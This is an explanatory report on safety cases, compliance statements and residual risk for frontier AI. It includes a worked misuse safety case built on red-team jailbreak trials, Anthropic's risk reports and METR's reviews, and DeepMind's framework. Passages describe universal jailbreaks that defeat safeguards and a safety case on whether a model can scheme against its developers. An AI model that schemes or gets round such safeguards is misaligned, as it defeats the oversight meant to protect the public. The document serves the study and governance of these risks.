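# Safety cases and compliance statements for frontier AI when risks remain open

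## Safety cases, attestations and the risk that remains

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers have written safety cases for nuclear plants, oil platforms and military aircraft for decades. Since 2024 researchers have proposed them for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and a few developers have begun to write them. An attestation is a formal statement, usually much shorter, in which a responsible person or company declares that certain facts are true or that the company meets certain requirements. Developers also publish system cards, which accompany a new model and describe its tests, risks and safeguards.

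Companies usually issue these documents while some safety problem is still unresolved. A filter may let too much through, or a monitoring team may still be hiring. Some chance of serious harm remains even when every safeguard works. Engineers use the term "residual risk" for the risk left after accounting for the safeguards in place. A company that signs under these conditions can describe every item truthfully and still leave a reader unsure whether it has complied with anything. Whether it has complied depends on exactly what it claimed, so it helps to examine one claim in detail.

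### A small safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objectives state what must be true for the system to be safe enough. The arguments explain why the evidence shows that the objectives are met, and the scope sets the conditions under which the case holds. The system is presumed unsafe until the developer has argued otherwise, so a developer who reports having run the best available tests must still give reasons to believe that the system is safe enough.

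A safety case for an AI assistant that anyone can use online might have as its top claim that the assistant, with its safeguards on, does not materially help a novice make a biological weapon. Both "novice" and "materially" need definitions. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) defines a novice as someone with little or no experience in the field and less than $30,000 to spend. Under its approach, help is material if it raises expected yearly harm above a threshold T that the developer set beforehand.

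A developer could argue that a weaker model lacks the ability to cause serious harm, but that argument is getting harder to make in biology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, describes a study in which models without safeguards gave substantially more help than internet access alone on proxy tasks for acquiring a bioweapon. Earlier studies had found small effects or none. Because the evidence is mixed, a prudent developer assumes that the model without safeguards would help someone acquire a bioweapon, and bases the safety case on the safeguards.

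| Claim | Evidence | State on the day of signing |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim: the safeguarded assistant does not materially help a novice make a biological weapon | Sub-claims A, B and C together | Depends on all three |
| A. The test requests cover the help a novice would need | Review by weapons and biosecurity experts | Finished |
| B. Getting round the safeguards costs a novice so much time that the added risk stays below T | Trials by hired attackers, fed into a risk model | Finished |
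| C. If someone defeats the safeguards, the company restores protection within a month | A written response policy, and a system for patching weaknesses | Policy written, patching system unfinished |

Most of the measurement is done for B. The developer hires a red team, people whose job is to get harmful answers out of the model, and records how many requests each member gets answered and how many hours they spend. The results count as evidence about novices only if the red team is at least as skilled and well supplied as novices are, and is well paid for success. Clymer and colleagues add that its members should hold no equity in the company.

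A risk model then turns hours into harm. Let *a* be the expected number of attempts a year, *D* the expected damage from a successful one, *f(t)* the distribution of time that novices will put in, and *p(t)* the chance of success after time *t*. The yearly risk is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The developer works this out once for a world without the assistant and once for a world with it, and the difference must stay under T. Safeguards enter the sum as delay. If a novice makes *Q* requests a day, *r* requests take *r/Q* days on an unprotected model, and evading the safeguards adds *E(r)* days. Writing p₀ for the chance of success with the unprotected model and p₁ for the protected one,

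p₁(r/Q + E(r)) = p₀(r/Q)

To use invented figures, if a novice makes forty requests at two a day, they take 20 days. If evading the safeguards takes another 60 days, the novice reaches on day 80 the chance of success that the model without safeguards would have given on day 20, and by then most novices may have quit. Several of the inputs are expert guesses, and Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with very uncertain parameters.

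Sub-claim C is needed because safeguards that work at first can fail later, once many more people are attacking them. The worst event is a universal jailbreak, a trick that makes the model answer any question as if it had no safeguards. Clymer and colleagues simulated one with example parameters and found that risk took about three months to pass T, since a novice needs time to exploit the opening. A response within one month would therefore come before risk passed T. They say that one month is arbitrary, and that it would be far too slow if a jailbreak let someone do large-scale harm within days. Their listed evidence that the developer will respond in time is the developer's own promise to do so, made in its policy.

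### What an open sub-claim does to the top claim

Suppose the patching system does not work yet, and the company's engineers would need four months to restore protection without it. Risk would then exceed T a month before the fix arrived, based on the simulated figures. Sub-claims A and B would not be affected and the test results would not change, but the top claim would no longer follow.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule for this, taken from an assurance method called Assurance 2.0. In that method, a "defeater" is a specific doubt about an argument. If reviewers uphold a defeater that directly contradicts a claim, they mark the claim false. If the defeater only removes the claim's support, or is still unresolved, they mark that claim and every claim above it unsupported. The top claim in the small case is therefore unsupported,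 which means that the assistant may be safe but the company no longer has grounds for saying so.

Barrett and colleagues took a fragment of a safety case with seven components and calculated that one must be 99.3% sure of each to be 95% sure of the whole. The same multiplication for the small case, with 99% confidence in A and in B and 60% in C, gives about 59% confidence in the top claim. This calculation assumes that the claims are independent and that the argument needs all of them. A case with several separate arguments for the same claim might support higher confidence. Barrett and colleagues also doubt that anyone can get credible figures as high as 99.3% for judgements about future events.

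The company has a few honest options. It can wait, or it can narrow the scope, say by offering the assistant only to vetted laboratories until the patching system runs. It can also find other support for C, such as a drill in which staff patch a planted weakness by hand within the month. It might instead record the doubt as residual and accept it, but Assurance 2.0 makes that difficult. Someone has to assess how severe and how likely the harm is and then accept it explicitly. Barrett and colleagues also treat residual doubts as minor by definition, and a missing patching system is not minor.

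Outside reviewers found this step missing from Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which argued that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, that is, by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) praised the case as unusually explicit, including about some of its own weak points. But Google DeepMind had neither estimated the risks behind those weak points nor explained why they were acceptable, and the reviewers held that nobody can accept a residual risk on that basis. They also could not tell whether the company had used the case in its decision to deploy or had meant it only as research.

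### From reactors to language models

The practice is older than most of the software it now covers. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Offshore oil followed after a disaster. The Piper Alpha platform exploded on 6 July 1988 and 167 people died, and, as Thompson and Taylor (2018), in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*, recount, the first of the inquiry's 106 recommendations was that operators submit a safety case for every installation. Regulations came in 1992. Operators finished putting the new regime in place in November 1995, according to Baily (1996), in *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*, and under it the regulator had to accept a safety case before operations began. In aviation, Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that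 three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case drawn in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way of diagramming claims and evidence. (The notation has a mark for claims that are still undeveloped, so an open sub-claim is easy to show.)

Engineers widely use safety cases, but Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence on whether they work. Most practitioners think they are effective. The Health Foundation, a British health charity that studied safety cases for use in hospitals, warned that they can become a paper exercise, stop reflecting everyday practice or be written by the wrong people. In 2006, an RAF Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard.

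The first detailed proposal for AI safety cases was *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, March 2024). It asks the developer to define the whole system, including the people involved, list the outcomes the system must never cause, and justify any assumptions about its setting. The developer then divides the system into parts and assesses the risk from each part alone and from the parts acting together. The paper sorts safety arguments into four types, illustrated by reasons a robber will not steal a diamond: he is an infant (inability), he is in jail (control), he is honest (trustworthiness), or the head of a reliable security firm vouches that the diamond is safe (deference). For AI, deference means relying on a credible AI adviser. The small case above is a control argument. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move from inability towards deference as models became more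 capable.

In October 2024, Buhl and colleagues added more detail on the institutions involved. In their account, the developer writes the case, someone else reviews it, and a board or a regulator decides. A top claim could be as exact as the objective they sketch, which is a yearly probability below one in ten million of an event that kills 1,000 or more people.

Feakins and colleagues think this literature uses the term "safety case" but omits much of the practice. The argument for safety cases in AI rests largely on their record in dangerous industries, and that record is relevant only if AI developers adopt the methods too. In those industries a safety case begins with the design and continues until decommissioning. Much of the AI work starts with a finished model and relies on whether tests find anything dangerous. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe to fly because of engineering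 decisions made throughout its development, and that testing is one step among many. The equivalent for a language model would include decisions about what to leave out of the training data. They also object to proposals in the 2024 paper by Clymer and colleagues. One was to turn safety arguments into fixed standards, which gives up the flexibility that justified safety cases. Another was to have outsiders write "risk cases" alongside safety cases, which British defence authorities had already examined and rejected. They warn of "paper safety", where a safety case only confirms what its writers had already decided.

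The complaint about timing applies well to the 2024 paper, which defines safety over a "deployment window", but less well to the 2025 misuse example, in which the red team keeps attacking after release. That example too, though, includes little about how the developer built the model. Feakins and colleagues also concede that frontier AI has no established standards from which to derive safety requirements, and that many quantitative methods from older industries will be hard to apply to it.

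*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats as an open question whether safety cases suit a technology that changes so fast. Engineers designed them for mature systems, and they are less useful when risks are numerous, ill-defined or hard to model. No safety case can rule out a risk that nobody has thought of, so relying on one may create a false sense of safety. The extra rigour that Feakins and colleagues want would reduce this problem but not remove it. For now, a signed top claim about an AI model should carry less weight than the same claim about a nuclear reactor.

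### Recording and owning the residual risk

Feakins and colleagues describe a settled routine for handling hazards in older industries. Engineers first try to eliminate a hazard. If they cannot, they reduce its likelihood or severity. They document every action taken on the remaining risk, and a "risk owner", the person or body with the duty to manage it, decides whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it. Hazards that still need work go into a hazard log, which may link to a tracking system that assigns the actions. In British practice, risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", and the owner may stop when the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

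The routine is harder to apply to an AI model than it looks. Feakins and colleagues use weapons knowledge as an example. The training data contains some of this knowledge and is too large for all of it to be removed. The developer therefore uses human feedback to train the model to refuse, finds this imperfect, and adds further training in which the model reasons about its safety rules. The risk owner then accepts that, as a side effect, the feedback training has made the model more likely to flatter users. The example gives no figure for the remaining weapons risk, which an owner would most want to know.

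It is also unclear who owns the remaining risk. Microsoft's published policy, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), gives the final decision to executive officers or their delegates. They act on a recommendation that must include an argument that the model's benefits outweigh any residual risk. This more or less names an owner, but one inside the company that profits from the release. Owners also tend to decide one risk at a time. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* found that developers' policies mostly set acceptance rules for individual risks and at most imply how to judge the total. A company could therefore accept a biological risk, a cyber risk and a loss-of-control risk separately, each just under its limit, without anyone having decided that the combined risk is acceptable.

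### What a signature covers

Microsoft's policy is an example of a safety framework, a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for, what thresholds it uses and what safeguards it applies. A framework applies to the whole company, whereas a safety case concerns one system. Buhl and colleagues point out that showing that the developer followed its framework is not enough to make a safety case. The developer must also explain why a model that satisfies the framework's thresholds is safe enough, because the thresholds could be wrong.

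An attestation can attach to either, and its truth depends on its wording. If the company behind the small case signs the statement "we have every safeguard our framework requires" while the patching system is unfinished, the statement is false. It would be true if it added "except the patching system, which we expect to finish on 1 June". Neither version is an argument that the assistant is safe, and the second can be true even when the top claim of the safety case is unsupported.

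People would call that second statement accurate but incomplete, a phrase that can refer to three different problems. The first is an incomplete document, which leaves out something it was required to contain. If the rules oblige the company to publish its response time and it does not, the document is incomplete even if the patching system runs perfectly, and the company can fix it in an afternoon by adding a paragraph. The second is an unfinished control, a safeguard that the company has promised or must have and that does not yet work as described. The patching system itself is an example. Adding text to the document won't fix an unfinished control, which belongs in a plan of action, a dated list that gives each unfinished control an owner and a closing date. The third is residual risk, which remains once the system works, because a patient novice might still get through in the weeks before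 a patch. Residual risk has no closing date, and somebody has to decide whether to accept it.

Confusing residual risk, unfinished controls and omitted facts tends to favour the signer. If the company lists an unfinished control as a residual risk, it no longer has a deadline for finishing it, and readers can mistake the omission of a required fact for work in progress.

Whether an accurate statement amounts to compliance depends on the kind of duty behind it. A reporting duty requires a company to state truthfully how things stand, while a performance duty requires it to have the safeguard in place and working. Buhl and colleagues come close to this distinction when they describe what a regulator might do with a safety case. It could require developers to submit one for information, with no power to penalise them or restrict deployment, or it could use the same document to judge whether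 the developer has done enough about the risk, as nuclear regulators do before they grant a licence. A company that discloses that its patching system is unfinished has fully complied with a reporting duty, but under a performance duty the same disclosure is an admission of breach, unless the rule temporarily accepts a dated plan in place of the safeguard. A promise in a voluntary safety framework can become either kind of duty, depending on what a law or a contract attaches to it.

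Five questions bring these differences out, for an AI developer as much as for a defence contractor or a maker of medical devices.

1. What does the responsible person sign? It may be an argument that the system is safe, a statement that controls work, or only a statement that a report is accurate.
2. How does the signer record gaps? A general caveat that safeguards are imperfect tells a reader almost nothing. An entry that names the patching system and what depends on it can be checked later.
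3. Who accepts the remaining risk? The answer might be an executive, a regulator, a customer or nobody in particular, and the people exposed to the risk are seldom the ones who accept it.
4. When must a gap close? Without a date, or with a date that the signer can move at will, an unfinished control may stay unfinished for years.
5. What follows a false statement? If the signer faces no penalty for a false entry and a delayed launch for a true one, the incentive is to write that the patching system works.

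## How Anthropic and Google DeepMind report risks and unfinished safeguards

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first safety framework of any AI developer in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, counts eleven other companies that have followed. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, 2026, and most of its firm commitments are about reporting. Anthropic commits to report how dangerous its models are and how well its safeguards work, but it commits to much less about what those safeguards must achieve.

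In earlier versions of its policy, Anthropic promised safeguards that would reduce the risk from its models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, in February 2026. It argued that if one developer pauses to build safeguards while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

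In a public log of the policy's versions, Anthropic (2026) accurately lists where it fell short of its stricter promises in the first year. It finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and the tests in one area could not establish the safety margin that the policy required. Anthropic judged the risk from all this minimal, then closed two of the gaps by relaxing the requirements, extending the testing interval from three months to six and dropping the fixed margin.

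GovAI thinks it is better, on balance, for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow in practice. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewritten policy broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. GovAI is probably right that readers learn more from a candid report than from a commitment nobody expects the company to keep. But outsiders now have fewer ways to show that Anthropic has broken a commitment.

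### Binding items and goals

The whole framework is voluntary, so "binding" here means only that Anthropic says it will do something without attaching a condition or calling it a goal. (The company handles its legal duties, such as those under California's SB 53, in separate documents.)

| Item | What Anthropic says | Kind of commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Risk reports | It will publish one every three to six months | Reporting duty with a deadline |
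| Safeguards described in a risk report | It will keep to the description, or else track and report noteworthy departures | Reporting duty where a performance duty might have been |
| Protections against known chemical and biological weapons | It will maintain or improve on the present set, though "specifics may change" | Performance duty, loosely worded |
| Frontier Safety Roadmap | It will publish goals for new safeguards and grade its own progress | The goals are not commitments, but the grading is |
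| Outside review | It will complete one if a report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions, or if a trust that oversees the company asks | Conditional duty |
| Industry-wide recommendations | It will use them as a guide, and delay development to meet them in a few situations that depend on competitors | Mostly aspiration |

The second row matters most for deciding whether accurately reporting a gap counts as compliance. If Anthropic describes a safeguard in one report, lets it lapse, and says so in the next, it has kept to the policy. Anthropic also says it should make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk, but outsiders would find an attempt hard to audit.

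Anthropic's risk reports must describe the safeguards in place on a stated coverage date, which may be up to 30 days before publication. For each type of threat, they must analyse the residual risk, which Anthropic calls "the leftover risk after accounting for our mitigations". Anthropic must also explain whether the benefits justify the risks, and list the cases where its practice departed from the previous report. The reports also cover some models that the company uses only internally, including any that carry out large-scale research with full autonomy.

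At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of the policy, approve each report and decide whether the company may go ahead. They tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, afterwards. But if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other developers' models would pose the danger anyway, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve. These rules make it clearer who accepts the residual risk than most developers' policies do, although all the approvers are part of Anthropic's own governance.

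Anthropic's policy itself provides only internal consequences if a report turns out to be false. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, the company must investigate, and the board receives an update every quarter. About once a year an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether the conclusions were right. At least 200 employees see each report without redactions. Until July 2026 the policy gave this access to all staff with regular clearance, who now get a version with minimal redactions.

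### One risk in the August 2026 report

Anthropic published its first risk report in February 2026. The sabotage section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is organized as numbered claims, much like a safety case. The first is about what to expect given earlier models and the incentives in training, and the second is about the company's own tests of its models' behavior. The second report, published on August 14, is 186 pages long. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, describes the models covered in that report as those of July 15, so Anthropic seems to have used its full 30 days.

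In its August report, Anthropic claimed that the risk from automated research was low and that it had not crossed its own threshold for automated research. The risk is that AI systems could speed up AI research so much that every other danger arrives before anyone is ready.

A company crosses that threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if it meets three conditions for "dramatic acceleration". First, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at double both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. Second, automation must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling. Third, still faster acceleration must look likely if the trend continues.

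Doubling the rate is a bigger step than it sounds, because progress in AI multiplies from year to year. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency in using it, so nine times the effective scale. Two such years bring 9 × 9 = 81 times. Progress has doubled when a single year brings the 81. If the rate is *k* times normal, then

yearly gain in effective scale = 9^k

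and the threshold lies at k = 2.

The evidence in August pointed towards the threshold but, in Anthropic's view, did not reach it. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's products and internal systems. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, adds that the leading indicators suggested acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". Anthropic was fairly confident that causes other than AI had produced the speed-up during 2025, but believed that its models had been "a key factor in the faster trends continuing". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary written for security specialists, reports that the company's best tests of research tasks had become too easy to tell strong models apart, so they provided little further evidence.

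Anthropic rated the remaining risk "low", as it did in February, but with less confidence. Its policy and roadmap include plans to complete ambitious security projects, systematically assess how its models behave, and log all critical AI development so that AI systems can search the logs for signs of trouble. Anthropic also plans to become better at finding weaknesses in its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them.

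In February 2026 Anthropic set January 1, 2027 as the target date for that last roadmap entry, named a test (a report comparing its own findings with those of outsiders in its reward programme) and said it had "moderate confidence" of success. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that it finished on October 6, nearly three months early, after comparing an automated system with the rewards programmes it had run between April and September. The entry is fairly close to a plan of action, because it has a date and a criterion, and Anthropic keeps the old wording public. But Anthropic judged the result itself, and if it had missed the date, it would only have had to say so. It can also revise the goals, though it says it will strive not to weaken one merely because it could not meet it.

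In the August report, Anthropic also raised its rating for misalignment, the risk that models pursue aims their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company gave recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason, and that it had an internal model that appeared stronger than anything it sold and had no plans to release it. Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that guard against help with weapons, and retrospectively worsened its rating for known chemical and biological weapons.

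The classifier gap is a better test of the policy than any planned safeguard. Anthropic fulfilled its reporting duty by disclosing the lapse. But it had also promised to maintain those filters, and an eleven-month gap is hard to reconcile with that promise, though the seriousness of the breach depends on what the filters were missing. No list of unfinished controls could have included the gap while it lasted, because the people who would have written the list did not know about it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz says his opinion of the company improved moderately. He writes that he would have expected mistakes at least as bad, but had not expected Anthropic to disclose all of them publicly.

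### METR checks the figure

Most of the wording on automated research gives an outsider little to test, because "low" and "fairly confident" could be consistent with a wide range of later events. The claim of "less than a factor of 2" is specific enough to test, and METR had the access to examine it.

METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February report had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied in part on a survey of how its staff used the models, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Earlier METR research had found that people give poorly calibrated answers to such surveys. The argument also overlooked the possibility that research could speed up greatly well before it was fully automated. The February section had no redactions on which Anthropic wanted comment, but METR's *Updated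 Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the section relied heavily on internal tests and monitoring that outsiders could not see.

METR saw a private version of the August report and much other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought the public report understated the acceleration, and that Anthropic might plausibly have crossed its threshold by July 15. Zinner recounts that METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from the private report's figures.

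A factor of 1.97 is "less than a factor of 2", but in the policy's example it means a yearly gain of about 76 times, against a threshold of 81, and no available measurement is nearly precise enough to separate the two. A reader of the public report would hardly have guessed that the estimate was so close to the threshold. The statement was accurate but misleading, which is a different fault from omitting or overstating a safeguard. METR's criticism was also limited, since most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not yet crossed the threshold in July.

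Anthropic changed its definition of the threshold during the same months, clarifying it in April and revising it on July 8, a week before METR's reference date. The revision made clear that a constant or slowing pace would not count, even if AI was sustaining it. Anthropic explained that it wanted to capture the start of runaway self-improvement and had found this hard to define in measurable terms. That seems a fair reason, and the change may well have improved the definition, but the company that must report crossing the threshold can also change it.

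### The assessment with most of its evidence removed

On the same day, METR published a broader assessment of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. Four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks on the assessment, which Mowshowitz quotes at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing, internal surveys, records of what AI agents cost to run, and about 15 interviews with key staff. In a few cases, it withheld information it considered too sensitive.

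METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and said the true multiple could be closer to 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is a composite of benchmark scores, which had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Applying the ends of that interval to the policy's example gives a yearly gain of between 27 and about 470 times, so it is unclear from the scores alone whether the company is above or below the threshold.

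METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current speed-up. Its best guess, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, was that AI accounted for about 80% of it. Staff who used the strongest internal model reported that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* explains that this figure comes from informal polls and interviews. It deserves little weight, for the reasons METR gave in May. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress within a year, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as new information came in, and it was not confident in its latest conclusion.

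METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any of it, and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to describe its access, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. 80,000 Hours reports that the cuts included most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, and that METR admits readers must now rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

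Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the danger METR had described. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but thought the company had made the right decision. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

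The second reason has some merit, since every competitor could use a recipe for faster AI research. But it also serves the company's commercial interest, so readers cannot tell which motive led to any particular redaction. A regulator who could read the full text in confidence would avoid this problem, and Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the company. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic of runaway AI progress who found that the public version "is missing too much". It also reports a more general complaint that METR can hardly act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff access close to that of employees, which would let METR see more but leave it just as dependent on the company's consent.

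Reviewers have more freedom in some reviews than in others. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it redacted nothing. The reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Under the policy's full review process, Anthropic would have no veto. A reviewer would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise publish anything, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct. The policy also requires the reviewer to judge whether the redactions are reasonable and whether any are relevant to a disagreement.

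### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, and its filings with the US securities regulator also described the same threshold. Zinner compares three versions. On October 26 the company warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2 it added that this had already occurred. On November 10, five days after METR's two publications, it said it had determined "that we have met this threshold". It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models."

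The policy allows this because its wording is "observe or expect". There is also a good case for using a forecast to trigger safeguards, because benchmark scores show the results of past research. A company that waits for them to establish a faster trend will act too late, and for a safety threshold that is worse than acting early.

A forecast is also harder to check. METR could examine the data on past acceleration, and it disputed how Anthropic had presented them. But Anthropic removed the forecasts for future models, among other things, from METR's public assessment. The filing does not specify which models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects, or when, so investors and other readers cannot test its conclusion.

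The day before the filing, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." As Zinner points out, both documents can be true, since the system card concerns a single model and the filing concerns the pace of the whole company. Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review when a heavily redacted report covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. It is unclear whether that rule applies if the company as a whole has crossed the threshold but no particular model has. A review is likely either way, because another passage lists outside review among the measures Anthropic plans once the threshold is met, but that passage does not specify how freely the reviewer could publish.

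The threshold works mainly as a warning, because meeting it does not require Anthropic to stop anything. The policy lists the security projects, the logging and the other planned measures but sets no deadline for them. The dates are in a roadmap that the company can amend. The policy also says that Anthropic cannot by itself guarantee the safety of AI this advanced. Anthropic promises to delay development if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or that every competitor that will soon have one has strong safeguards and Anthropic's are worse. It concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either is true. In the November filing, it said it was still "evaluating the implications".

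### Google DeepMind's safety case reviews

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The company also sets a lower alert threshold for each level so that its tests can detect a model approaching that level. When a model reaches a critical capability level, staff must write a safety case showing how they have reduced the risk, and an internal governance body must find the case adequate before general release. The September version extended these reviews to large internal deployments of models that reach the levels for AI research, because such a model could do harm even if it is never released.

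Google DeepMind's rule that an inadequate safety case should block a launch is closer to a performance duty than anything in Anthropic's current policy. The rule's strength depends on the people who apply it, and they work for the company that wants to launch. Google DeepMind also said in the February 2025 version of its framework that its adoption of these measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Anthropic made much the same reservation a year later.

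Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in 2025, had passed the alert threshold for the company's cyberattack capability level but had not reached the level itself. A model reaches that level if it helps so much with high-impact attacks that their cost falls to a tenth or less. Google DeepMind said that a revised version might reach the level within a few months, and that it had sped up its work on mitigations in response and was putting a plan into effect.

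This early warning was useful, and Google DeepMind gave it before it had to defend a safeguard that did not yet work. But the company gave few details about the unfinished controls, naming no particular mitigation and setting no date for completing them. Because the model was still below the capability level for cyberattacks, the framework did not require a safety case on them, so nobody had to decide formally whether the unfinished safeguards were good enough for the model already on sale. Google DeepMind did write a safety case on scheming for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but outside reviewers were unsure whether it had played any part in the decision to deploy.

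In November 2025, Google DeepMind published a separate report on the framework alongside the model card for Gemini 3 Pro, covering each risk area in turn. That format makes it easier to compare successive models. The new model had again passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks without reaching the critical capability level. An alert can evidently last for months and carry over to the next generation of models, and a reader would want to know how far the accelerated mitigations had progressed in the meantime.

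### How outsiders score the frameworks

Two projects have graded these policies against a common standard. One is the AI Safety Index, from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. For the winter 2025 edition, the institute's staff used public documents and a company questionnaire to gather evidence on eight companies under 35 indicators. A panel of independent experts then gave letter grades in six areas, from risk assessment to information sharing. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ overall, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five were in the D range. No company got above a D on planning for existential risk. The index is the broader of the two projects because the panel graded conduct as well as written policies, but this also leaves more to each expert's judgement.

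*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025, looked only at the documents, but in much finer detail. It scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria were grouped under identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Total scores ran from 8% to 35%. Companies could improve a good deal by copying one another, but a framework that combined the best practice found among the twelve would still have scored only 52%.

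Both projects finished before Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, and they scored written frameworks, which show what a company has promised and may differ from what it does. The eleven-month classifier gap would not have lowered Anthropic's score on any of the 65 criteria while it lasted. But the weaknesses that the researchers found in nearly every framework directly affect the reports that companies now publish under them. Hardly any company had stated in numbers how much risk it would tolerate, or said at what level of capability it would pause development. Without a numerical limit on risk, a reader who is told that the residual risk is "low" cannot tell whether it is low enough.

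## California's SB 53 and the disputes over OpenAI's model releases

Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote their safety frameworks as voluntary policies, but some promises of this kind now have legal force in California. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It lets each large developer write its own safety framework, then requires the developer to follow it. The first public disputes over that requirement have involved OpenAI. In February 2026 and again in September, a watchdog group accused the company of breaking the law. In November the state sued OpenAI over the safety of its model testing, but under older statutes.

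### What the law requires

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, and then convened a working group. SB 53 was meant to carry out the group's recommendations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 53* (2025), described the new bill as "very light-touch". It required developers only to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, and set no standard for how safe a model must be.

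The enacted text of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", which also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

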